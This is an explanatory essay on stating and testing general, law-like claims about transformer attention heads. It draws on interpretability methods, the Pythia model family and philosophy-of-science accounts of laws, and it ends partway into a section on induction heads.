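# Can there be laws of transformer behaviour? Stating and testing general claims about attention heads

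## What attention heads do and how claims about them are checked

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Transformers contain many small units called attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of a text to later parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, have examined individual heads and found many with a recognisable job. Some attend to the previous word, some link verbs to their subjects, and some, called induction heads, continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Heads with the same job seem to appear in many separately trained models, so a researcher might claim that every model of a certain kind develops such a head. To check that claim, the researcher needs a definition of the job, a way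 to measure it, and a statement of which models and texts the claim covers.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which may be one token when a space precedes it and two ("R", "alph") otherwise. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that ranges from several hundred entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer has several attention heads side by side and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP transforms each token's vector separately, so information can travel from one token to another only through the heads.

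Each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. The residual stream at each token is the original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a matrix converts this sum into one number, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the logits determine each token's probability.

It also makes sense to talk about a single head because the heads' outputs are added together. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head can be treated as multiplying its result by its own block of the layer's output matrix and adding the product to the residual stream. This is equivalent to the usual implementation, which joins the results of all heads in a layer end to end and multiplies them by the whole matrix, making it harder to see each head's separate contribution.

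### The formula, and one example by hand

The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The attention score of token $i$ for token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and the softmax function turns scores into attention weights:

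$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum covers only token $i$ and the tokens before it, because a model that predicts the next token must not see ahead. All weights are positive and those of one token add up to 1. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by its output matrix $W_O$:

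$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The head's four matrices act only in pairs. The product $W_Q^T W_K$, called the QK part, determines where the head reads, and the product $W_O W_V$, called the OV part, determines what it writes after reading there.

Take the prompt "Rain fell hard" and a head at work on the last token. Suppose its scores are 2 for "Rain", 0 for "fell" and 1 for "hard" itself. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, with a sum of 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. Suppose also that the residual stream has just two entries, and that the OV part turns the three tokens' vectors into (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). The head's output is

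$$0.665\,(2,0) + 0.090\,(0,1) + 0.245\,(0,2) = (1.33,\ 0.58)$$

If the residual stream at "hard" stood at (0.50, 1.00) before, it now stands at (1.83, 1.58).

If the score of "Rain" rises from 2 to 3, its weight climbs to 0.844. The weight on "hard" drops from 0.245 to 0.114, although its own score has not changed, because the weights must sum to 1. For this reason, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) caution in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that explaining one score does not yet explain the attention pattern. If the scores instead keep their original values but the OV part writes (−2, 0) for "Rain" rather than (2, 0), the attention weights do not change, but the output becomes (−1.33, 0.58).

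Beyond the first layer of a real model, $x_i$ already contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, so a head's QK part does not by itself determine where the head attends. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score also depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

### Evidence from patterns, weights and interventions

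The easiest evidence to get about a head is its attention pattern, the table of attention weights it produces on a prompt. These patterns need to be compared with a baseline. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four "subject-verb heads" in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads that is a standard model for this research. A head qualifies if its largest weight at a verb picks out the subject at least 10% more often than a rule that always picks the word just before the verb, where the subject most often is. Without that comparison, a head that only attends to the previous word would be mistaken for one that tracks subjects.

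A researcher can also examine a head's matrices directly. To look for copying, Elhage and colleagues multiplied a head's OV part by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The resulting table shows how attention to any token changes the logit of every token. Positive eigenvalues of this table indicate, roughly, groups of tokens that raise their own logits, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. This method needs no prompts, which makes it attractive for testing general claims. But it doesn't show when the head attends to anything worth copying, and Elhage and colleagues warn that a head whose table has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of some token it attends to.

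In an intervention, researchers change the head and record what happens to the model's output. The simplest intervention is ablation. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, which in the example above would leave the residual stream at (0.50, 1.00). But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's average output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy for this reason. They instead replaced outputs with their mean over a reference set of prompts, which removes what varies between prompts and keeps what is constant.

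Activation patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it with two prompts and three runs of the model. The first run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the model's internal activity. The second uses "The Colosseum is in" and yields "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activity with that component's saved activity from the first run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that component carried information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate where the model handles the language of the text.

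The direction of patching also matters. Putting activity from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and putting clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two tests can give different results. If a later component needs input from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If input from either A or B is enough, corrupting only one leaves the behaviour intact, and restoring either one brings it back.

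Ordinary mistakes can undermine any of these checks. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited existing code meant to switch off single heads in GPT-2 small. The code zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed all the heads. On a simple copying task, the effects of this procedure had almost no correlation with those of correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

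With the error fixed, Huang picked five heads using half the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. The effect was real, but its link to copying was doubtful. The heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and it shrank in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Accuracy would have been useless for this comparison because GPT-2 small already gets 0% of the arithmetic problems right, so ablation could not lower its score.

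### Why a pattern does not establish a cause

The dispute is older than most work on heads. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) showed, mainly for recurrent networks, that one can construct very different attention weights that yield practically the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied that fixed attention weights did as well as learned ones on some of the datasets, so changing the weights there could prove little either way. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace the now common distinction between plausible and faithful explanations to this exchange. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one correctly predicts what interventions do.

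In transformers the gap has several sources. One is that the attention weight leaves out what the OV part writes. Wang and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small. Their test sentences introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then name John again as the giver of an object and stop just before the recipient, so the next word should be "Mary". Several "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, while two "negative name movers" attend in the same way but lower it.

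Another source is redundancy. Timkey and Linzen forced all four subject-verb heads to look only at the wrong noun, such as "window" in "The woman by the window is". They scored the model's preference between continuations on a scale where 1 matches its preference in a sentence with only the true subject and 0 matches its preference in a sentence with only the other noun. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject. These heads did not clearly matter more than four random ones when measured on pairs of continuations, but they mattered modestly more when measured on the whole distribution of next words. The test shows that heads with a clean grammatical pattern can have a small effect, but it used only 48 English sentences with a single construction in one model, which is too little to dismiss syntax heads in general.

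Redundancy can also make a head seem less important than it is. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over copying names only after the usual heads are ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which later components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution. A small ablation effect may therefore mean either that a head does nothing or that other components compensate when it is removed.

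Some experiments change the attention pattern directly. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reset only the query and key matrices of selected heads, either to zero or to their values after one step of training, and compared the damage with that from resetting other heads in the same layer. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) took a head's attention weights from a later stage of training and inserted them into the same model at an earlier stage, without changing the value vectors. The paper had to discard many apparently causal heads because the inserted weights only increased attention to the first token, a behaviour known as an attention sink.

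### Circuits

Few behaviours depend on a single head. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the interactions between them. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, which in practice means a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of the model's performance on one task. Their circuit for completing the Mary and John sentences has 26 heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer the name mover heads away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name.

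The circuit was judged on whether it performs the task as well as the full model (faithfulness), whether it includes everything the model uses for the task (completeness) and whether it leaves out parts the task doesn't need (minimality). It did better than a simpler alternative but failed the hardest tests. The sentences came from 15 templates, so the findings cover only those templates until someone tests others.

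### What can differ between models, and the Pythia family

Anyone making a general claim about heads has to specify which differences between models and between prompts it is supposed to hold across. Models differ in architecture, size, training data, stage of training and seed (the random starting point of a training run). Prompts differ in language, subject, length and whether they resemble natural text. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on the prompt under study and say they do not expect a head to play only that role on a broader range of prompts.

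The widest gap may be in architecture. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 model releases from 14 lineages and finds that designs still vary. Some layers compare each token with only a selection of earlier ones. Others compress earlier tokens into a running summary from which no single token can be retrieved, and these layers have no softmax weights of the kind defined above.

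Many researchers who want to vary one factor at a time use Pythia, a family of open models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) built for this purpose. The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). All eight use softmax attention over all earlier tokens, with rotary embeddings, and were trained in the same order on the Pile, a mostly English collection of text. A second set was trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. The team released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for every model: one from before training starts, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

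The original suite has only one run per size and dataset, so researchers cannot use it to tell how much of a result is due to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest sizes, 14 and 31 million, are not among the original eight, but each already had one run.

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Seeds (standard Pile) |
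|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 10 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 10 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 10 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 1 |

The 1B model has a third as many heads as the 410M model and fewer layers, so an apparent trend with size in this family may be a trend with depth or with the number of heads. Similarly, changing the seed in these runs changes both the initial parameters and how documents are grouped into batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

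Across seeds, average accuracy was mostly stable, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Two of the ten 410M runs were outliers, with sudden spikes in their training loss. A claim that a kind of head appears "in every run" therefore has to specify beforehand whether such runs count. The model family has no repeated seeds above 410 million parameters, so it can't be used to check such claims across seeds in larger models.

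## What makes a generalisation a law, and how to write one about heads

Suppose a researcher examined all ten seeds of Pythia 160M and found in each a head that attends to the previous token. That finding would cover only ten networks, but the researcher would probably want to draw broader conclusions, such as that an eleventh run would contain such a head, or that training on French text would have produced one too. Only some true generalisations support conclusions like these, and philosophers of science have spent decades studying how these generalisations differ from the rest.

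### Coins, spheres and ideal systems

Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher who shaped this debate from the 1940s on, held that a law supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if things were different. If all the coins in his pockets were copper, that generalisation would not be a law, because a silver coin slipped into a pocket would stay silver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* credits him with the further idea that whether a generalisation is a law is connected with whether its instances confirm it. Nine copper wires that conduct electricity are good evidence that a tenth will, whereas nine copper coins from one pocket are little evidence that the next coin is copper.

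The scope of a generalisation does not determine whether it is a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no gold sphere is a mile wide, and no uranium sphere is either. Both statements are unrestricted, but only the second looks like a law, because that much uranium would exceed its critical mass. Laws can also be restricted, since Galileo's law of free fall applies only on Earth. A claim limited to Pythia models could therefore be a law, and a pattern found in every model ever trained could still be an accident.

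One weakness of Goodman's test is that accidental truths also support some counterfactuals. All his coins would still be copper if he had worn a different hat. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, accordingly lists support for counterfactuals among the criteria that, as usually formulated, fail to separate laws from accidents. Goodman himself found a puzzle about confirmation too. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examined it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody did. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same stones seem to support incompatible predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. One could similarly define a kind of head that attends to the previous token in models released before 2030 and to the first token in later models, and all the previous-token heads found so far would fit the definition.

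Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, judged generalisations together instead of one at a time. He considered every true theory of the world, each made up of axioms and all their consequences. Some theories are simple but contain little information, and others contain more but need many axioms. The ideal theory best balances simplicity and information, and a law is any regularity that belongs to it. The uranium statement plausibly follows from quantum theory and facts about uranium, so including it takes no extra axiom. The gold statement would need its own axiom and would add almost no information.

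But simplicity depends on vocabulary. Lewis pointed out that any theory, however complicated, can be restated as "everything is F" by inventing a predicate F that applies to exactly the things in worlds where the theory is true. Every regularity would then count as a law. He therefore allowed only "perfectly natural" properties in the axioms, meaning the sort that physics discovers. It is unclear whether attention heads count as natural parts of a network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that heads, like neurons, often don't correspond to meaningful functions, and they doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. However, each head adds its own separate term to the residual stream, which makes heads natural units of the calculation, though not necessarily of what the model has learned.

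Lewis's account also counts as laws some regularities that merely reflect how things started out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that the planets of the solar system orbit in nearly the same plane, which would add a lot of information to a theory for little loss of simplicity. Similarly, developers of language models copy one another's designs and train on overlapping text, so a pattern found in all their models may reflect that shared origin and disappear in a model built differently. In *Toward a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, Dorst argues against Lewis's standard, the balance of simplicity and strength, and proposes one based on prediction.

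### Degrees of stability

Woodward asked whether a generalisation can explain anything, instead of whether it is a law. To explain something, it must be invariant, meaning it would continue to hold under some interventions on the variables it relates. An intervention on X with respect to Y changes X so that any resulting change in Y occurs only through X.

His main example is a common cause. If X causes both Y and Z, then Y and Z rise and fall together, and they will keep doing so through many changes in unrelated conditions, such as the price of tea in China. But if an experimenter sets Y with a randomising device, Z no longer changes with it. Something similar could easily happen with heads. A model's attention to previous tokens and its skill at arithmetic might both improve during training, and could be closely correlated across hundreds of checkpoints. If ablating the previous-token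 heads left arithmetic unharmed, the correlation would not explain the skill.

Mendel's law of segregation, that half of an organism's gametes carry one copy of a gene and half carry the other, is invariant in this sense. Biologists can use it to work out what would happen to a population if its genes had started at different frequencies. Woodward allows such a generalisation to have exceptions and to mention particular places or objects. But he defines an intervention as a kind of causal process, so his account of laws relies on causation and can't be used to explain it without circularity. This matters less for attention heads, because researchers can overwrite a head's output directly and know exactly what they changed.

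Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of biology, also gave up the division into laws and accidents. In *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, she proposed placing generalisations on scales of stability, strength and degree of abstraction. A generalisation is stable, roughly, to the extent that the conditions it depends on persist across space and time. The conservation of mass-energy is very stable, the generalisation about the copper in Goodman's pockets is hardly stable at all, and Mendel's law falls in between. She had argued earlier, in *Pragmatic Laws*, for judging laws by their function, which is to ground expectations. Mitchell's approach suits heads well, since a pattern might hold across seeds but not across training data. The common cause is again a difficulty, because the correlation between Y and Z can be very stable without explaining anything. This is why Woodward insists on stability under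 interventions in particular.

Lange, in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, rejects the idea of a continuum between accidents and laws. He grants that accidents can survive some changes but holds that the invariance of laws differs in kind. If he is right, no amount of extra stability turns an accident into a law. For claims about heads, we can largely avoid this dispute by always stating the range over which a claim is supposed to hold. A claim then counts as a law here if it has a stated domain and supports predictions both about unexamined cases in that domain and about what would happen under specified changes. This lets us describe a claim as holding for new seeds but not for new architectures, without deciding how much stability is enough.

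### Other things being equal

Reutlinger, Schurz and colleagues (2024) observe that philosophers traditionally took physics as their model and expected laws to be true, universal statements. Biology and psychology have few such statements. Their generalisations usually have an explicit or tacit *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause.

The clause does no harm when it stands for a list of conditions that people can check, as it does in the Hardy–Weinberg law in genetics. If 60% of the copies of a gene in a population are type A and 40% are type a, one generation of random mating will yield 36% AA, 48% Aa and 16% aa, provided there is no mutation, migration, selection or random drift. Biologists can check for migration without knowing whether the prediction came true, so a population that met all the conditions but departed from these figures would count against the law.

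An "other things being equal" clause makes a claim untestable when a failed prediction is the only evidence that something interfered. For example, suppose the claim is that, other things being equal, training produces a previous-token head. If a run has no such head, a defender can say that something must have gone wrong in that run, so no run could count against the claim. To make the claim testable, the defender has to specify in advance what counts as interference and how to detect it without relying on the failed prediction. For the Pythia seeds, a suitable rule might exclude any run whose training loss jumps by more than a stated amount, whatever its heads look like.

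Exceptions to claims about ablation must also be testable. A researcher who says that removing a head damages the output "unless other heads compensate" can explain away any null result. The researcher can test for compensation by holding the later components at their pre-ablation outputs and measuring the damage again. Too many exceptions also stop a claim from being general, since a claim restricted to models with the same architecture, data, size and seed covers only one model.

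### A template for claims about heads

Most claims about heads fit the following pattern. For every model in a stated population and every prompt regime in a stated family, the heads that rule S picks out have a measured quantity Q within ε of a predicted value, in at least a share 1−δ of cases. Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the population, $\mathcal{R}$ for the family of regimes, $S(M)$ for the heads that the rule selects in model $M$, and $q$ for the predicted value:

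$$\text{for all } M \in \mathcal{M} \text{ and } R \in \mathcal{R}: \quad \Pr_{h \in S(M),\; x \sim R}\big(\,|Q(h,x) - q| \le \varepsilon\,\big) \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

A case here is a pair of one selected head and one prompt drawn from the regime.

If a claim leaves its population vague, people tend to redraw the boundaries when a counterexample turns up. "Transformers" could include untrained networks, as well as newer designs in which some layers have no softmax attention weights to measure. The population also has to include models that nobody has trained yet. A claim about only the ten existing seeds of Pythia 160M just summarises those ten, much like a statement about the coins in Goodman's pocket. To predict what an eleventh seed will do, the claim has to cover any run of the same training recipe.

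The prompt regimes need the same care, because a head that copies names in English sentences may do something else in code. "95% of cases" is also meaningless without a stated distribution of prompts, because the figure depends on how often each type of prompt comes up.

Rule S can be a threshold or a ranking. A ranking rule such as "the head with the highest score" always selects a head, even in a model where no head performs the function in question. A threshold rule such as "all heads above 0.5" may select none, and then any claim about all the selected heads is vacuously true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates vacuous truth with the statement that all plaid pandas weigh five pounds. A claim with a threshold rule therefore needs a clause stating that the rule selects at least one head.

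The definition of Q must include a way of averaging it. A head whose weight on the previous token averages 0.5 may give that token half its attention at every position, or all its attention at half the positions and none at the rest. The predicted value must come from a theory or from other models, because a value calculated from the heads under test will fit them however they behave. The prediction may be a formula, such as one that falls with depth, as long as the researcher writes it down beforehand. The tolerance ε must be small enough to exclude some possible results. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so a prediction of 0.5 with an ε of 0.5 excludes none.

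The share δ is ambiguous unless it is clear what counts as a case. Suppose a researcher tests one selected head in each of ten models on 100 prompts, and the prediction holds in 950 of the 1,000 cases. The 50 failures could be five in each model, or they could all be in one model, which failed on half its prompts. With δ at 0.05, only the first outcome satisfies the template, because the prediction must hold for at least 95% of prompts within each model. Reporting only the pooled 95% hides this difference.

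### When the selection rule and the measurement coincide

The easiest way to produce a law with no content is to use the same measurement for both S and Q. Suppose a researcher defines previous-token heads as those that give the previous token more than half of their attention on a set of prompts, then reports that previous-token heads give the previous token more than half of their attention on those prompts. No network could violate this law because, as with Lewis's predicate F, the result comes entirely from the definition.

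Researchers rarely state the circular argument this plainly. It is easier to miss when they choose heads because ablating them has a large effect on copying, then cite that effect as evidence that copying depends on a few heads. Huang avoided this by testing the chosen heads on examples that were not used to choose them.

Using new prompts restores some content to the claim. If S picks heads by their attention on English prose and Q is their attention on Python code, the claim is that a head's way of attending carries over from prose to code, which could easily be false. Even new prose from the same source tests the claim somewhat, since the top head among 144 probably scored so high partly by luck and is likely to score lower the second time. But all these claims are still about attention patterns.

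A claim is more informative when S and Q measure different things. Timkey and Linzen, for example, chose their subject-verb heads by attention pattern but measured their effect on the model's preferences. Their selection rule did not guarantee a large effect, so they could find a small one. In intermediate cases, the two measurements have different names but are algebraically related. For instance, a score computed from a head's QK part partly determines its attention pattern. Before testing a claim that links the two, a researcher should work out how strong the link would be in a network with random weights.

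### What would refute each form of claim

Claims about heads differ in logical form, and the form determines what evidence could count against them.

| Form | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Every run of the Pythia 160M recipe has a previous-token head | One run without such a head |
| Statistical | At least 95% of such runs have one | A sample with more failures than chance would explain |
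| Existential | Some run has one | Only a search of every possible run |
| Conditional | If a run's training text contains code, it has one | A run trained on code without such a head |

The strength of the evidence for or against a statistical claim depends on the number of runs. If 95% of runs had the head, three or more of ten independent runs would lack it only about 1.2% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against the claim. Finding the head in all ten runs is weaker support than it seems, because this would still happen about 5% of the time if only 74% of runs had the head.

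A purely existential claim about possible runs makes a poor law, because one example proves it and it is practically impossible to refute. Many claims in this field put an existential inside a universal by saying that every model has at least one head that does a certain job. Anyone can refute such a claim by checking all the heads of a single model that lacks one. But the claim gets easier to satisfy as models grow. Pythia 12B has thirty times as many heads as Pythia 70M, which gives it more chances for a head to pass the threshold by accident. A fair comparison has to allow for this.

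Only models that meet the condition can test a conditional claim. A run trained without code is irrelevant to the example in the table, whether or not it has a previous-token head. Conditionals are also easy to misread as causal claims. Even if every run trained on code has the head, the code may not be the cause. To find out, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with and without code, which is an intervention in Woodward's sense.

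### One observation in three versions

"Some heads attend to the previous token" is a typical finding about heads, and it is not yet clear what it claims.

The claim is trivial if read literally, because softmax weights are always positive, so every head in every softmax transformer, even an untrained one, attends to the previous token to some degree. Adding a threshold helps only if the threshold depends on prompt length. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the previous token a weight of 1/2 at the second position, 1/3 at the third and so on. These weights average 0.21 over a prompt of ten tokens and 0.04 over one of 100. With a fixed threshold of 0.2, the same head would therefore qualify as a previous-token head on the short prompt but not on the long one.

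A testable version fills every slot of the template. The population could be all existing and future runs of the Pythia recipe with 70, 160 or 410 million parameters. In each run, rule S picks the head with the highest average weight on the previous token over a fixed set of English passages. The regimes are 100-token sequences of fresh English prose, Python code and random tokens. Q is the head's average weight on the previous token in one sequence. The prediction is 0.8, with ε at 0.2 and δ at 0.05, so Q must lie between 0.6 and 1 in at least 95% of sequences.

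These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how easily a claim of this form could turn out to be false. With 30 existing runs and three regimes, there are 90 combinations, and a clear failure in any one of them refutes the claim. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.04, far below the predicted range. The two outlier runs at 410 million parameters count, because nothing in the claim excludes them. S and Q are the same measurement on different prompts, so the claim is that the habit carries over to new text. It doesn't cover whether the model needs the head. To cover that, one would replace Q with the change in the model's predictions after ablating the head.

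The overstrong version says that every transformer has a head that attends only to the previous token. This is false for the same reason that the literal reading is trivial. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, except through rounding, so no head can attend to only one of several tokens. Changing "only" to "almost only" fixes this, but "every transformer" still includes untrained networks, and the claim still doesn't specify any prompts.

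### Formal languages for mechanistic claims

The template describes the behaviour of selected heads but not how they fit into the model's computation. Researchers have developed stricter languages for describing this, and most statements in these languages are about one model at a time.

The most general is causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks. Its central idea, as Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) summarise it in *Mechanistic?*, is that a causal model with less detail can be a faithful simplification of the true one. Suppose a network adds three digits, and someone proposes that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. The proposal includes a map showing where the network stores the intermediate sum. For 2 + 3 + 4 that sum is 5, and for 5 + 1 + 7 it is 6. If the proposal is right, patching the activity at that place from the second problem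 into the first should make the network answer 6 + 4 = 10. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer that the simple model predicts.

Each map belongs to one network, but the same simple model can have maps to many networks. One could claim that for every network trained on this task, there is a map with an accuracy of at least 95%. This is again an existential claim inside a universal one, and its strength depends on which maps are allowed. If researchers can use very complicated maps, they may find one that fits for almost any network.

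Some advocates of the causal approach want an explanation to cover the complete path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads would not meet this standard, because the explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it turns attention to the earlier token into a prediction. A law about one type of head could be true and well tested without explaining the complete path.

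Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, borrow their method from the analysis of computer programs. They treat the network as a program that works on vectors and its interpretation as one that works on readable symbols, with one step for each part of the network. A function α translates the network's vectors into symbols, and a function γ translates symbols back into vectors. Their four axioms come from applying two checks in two ways, to each step by itself and to all the steps up to that point run in sequence. The first check is whether the interpretation's symbols match the translated vectors inside the network. The second is whether the final output stays the same when the analyst feeds the interpretation's result back into the network.

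The sequential checks matter because small errors can add up. If each of 25 steps is wrong on a different 4% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on every input even though each step is right on 96% of them. Palumbo and colleagues argue that causal abstraction, as researchers apply it, is incomplete here because interchange intervention accuracy does not directly compare the internal steps.

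An interpretation passes if each axiom holds with a probability of at least 1−ε on inputs from a stated distribution. This ε is a failure rate, so it corresponds to δ in the template above. The analyst only has to run the model on test inputs, count the violations and calculate a confidence interval. Palumbo and colleagues tested an existing interpretation of a network that performs modular addition and their own interpretation of a new two-layer transformer with five heads. The transformer decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true, and it was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to their interpretation, its early layers sort the formula into clauses, and its later layers try the possible combinations of true and false values for the variables (32 for five variables).

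The axioms state the distribution of inputs and the permitted error more explicitly than most papers on heads do. But they apply to one model, split into parts in one way, and the analyst must construct new α and γ for each interpretation. They also require discrete values, so an attention weight of 0.8 would first have to become something like "above one half". Palumbo and colleagues consider the axioms necessary but possibly not sufficient. Both of their networks were small, and each was trained for a single task. A law about heads in language models would also have to state that a similar interpretation satisfies the axioms in every model of a population.

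Gross and colleagues (2024) use an account of how a model works to prove a bound on its performance, instead of estimating performance from a sample of inputs. For a small enough model, one can prove such a bound without understanding how it works, because a computer can try every input. There are only 6.25 million sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50. For sequences of 100 tokens, the number of inputs has 170 digits, so a proof has to take a shorter route, for example by showing that a head's score for the right token always exceeds its scores for the others by some margin. An account that misdescribes the model will not support a tight bound. The guarantee covers every input in the stated domain, including rare ones that a random test would probably miss, but it holds only for the exact weights used in the proof. The same argument may work for a model trained from another seed,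 but someone has to run it again on the new weights and may get a much weaker bound.

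## Induction heads, the best-known candidate

Induction heads are a good first case for the template because researchers know how they work in small models and can detect them in large ones with a simple score. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, and A now appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice, so an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs", but the next name is "Potter". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that a model became worse at predicting "Potter" there when its induction heads formed during training.

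### How two heads continue a pattern

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. At the first occurrence of the pair A B, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from B to A. Its OV part adds a vector to the residual stream at B that identifies A as the preceding token. The residual stream at B then contains information about both B and the token before it.

When A appears again, an induction head in a later layer computes a query from it. The head's QK part gives a high score to positions whose mark matches A, so the head attends mostly to B. Its OV part then copies B by writing a vector that raises B's logit. These steps don't depend on which tokens A and B are, so the same two heads can continue a pair that never occurred in the training data.

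A standard head can't do this alone. Its score for two positions depends only on the residual streams at those positions, and before the first layer the residual stream at B contains no information about the preceding token. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) confirmed the division of labour between layers in a two-layer model trained on a controlled task. The experiment removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output but kept what they passed to the second layer. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so by the end of training the first-layer heads affected accuracy almost entirely through the second layer.

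### Scores for detecting induction heads

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice in a row. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens have to be random because a model may continue "New" with "York" from memory, but is very unlikely to have memorised a random pair.

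The prefix-matching score is the head's average attention weight on the right token. For $n$ random tokens followed by the same $n$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

In the sequence K P T M K P T M, the score averages the attention weight from the second K to the first P, from the second P to the first T, and so on. With the usual $n = 50$, a perfect head scores 1 and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

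This score doesn't measure what the head writes. To measure copying, researchers can convert the head's output directly into logits and calculate how much of the increase goes to the right token, but this leaves out what later layers do with the output. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used activation patching instead. They copied a head's activations from a prompt with a repeated random sequence into one without the repetition, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. In Llama-2-7b, the results correlated at 0.63 with an attention score much like prefix matching, so attention is a useful but imperfect guide to which heads copy.

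### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in the prompt without changing its parameters. They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so a lower loss at token 500 than at token 50 means the model benefits from the longer context. Later papers call this measure the token-loss difference.

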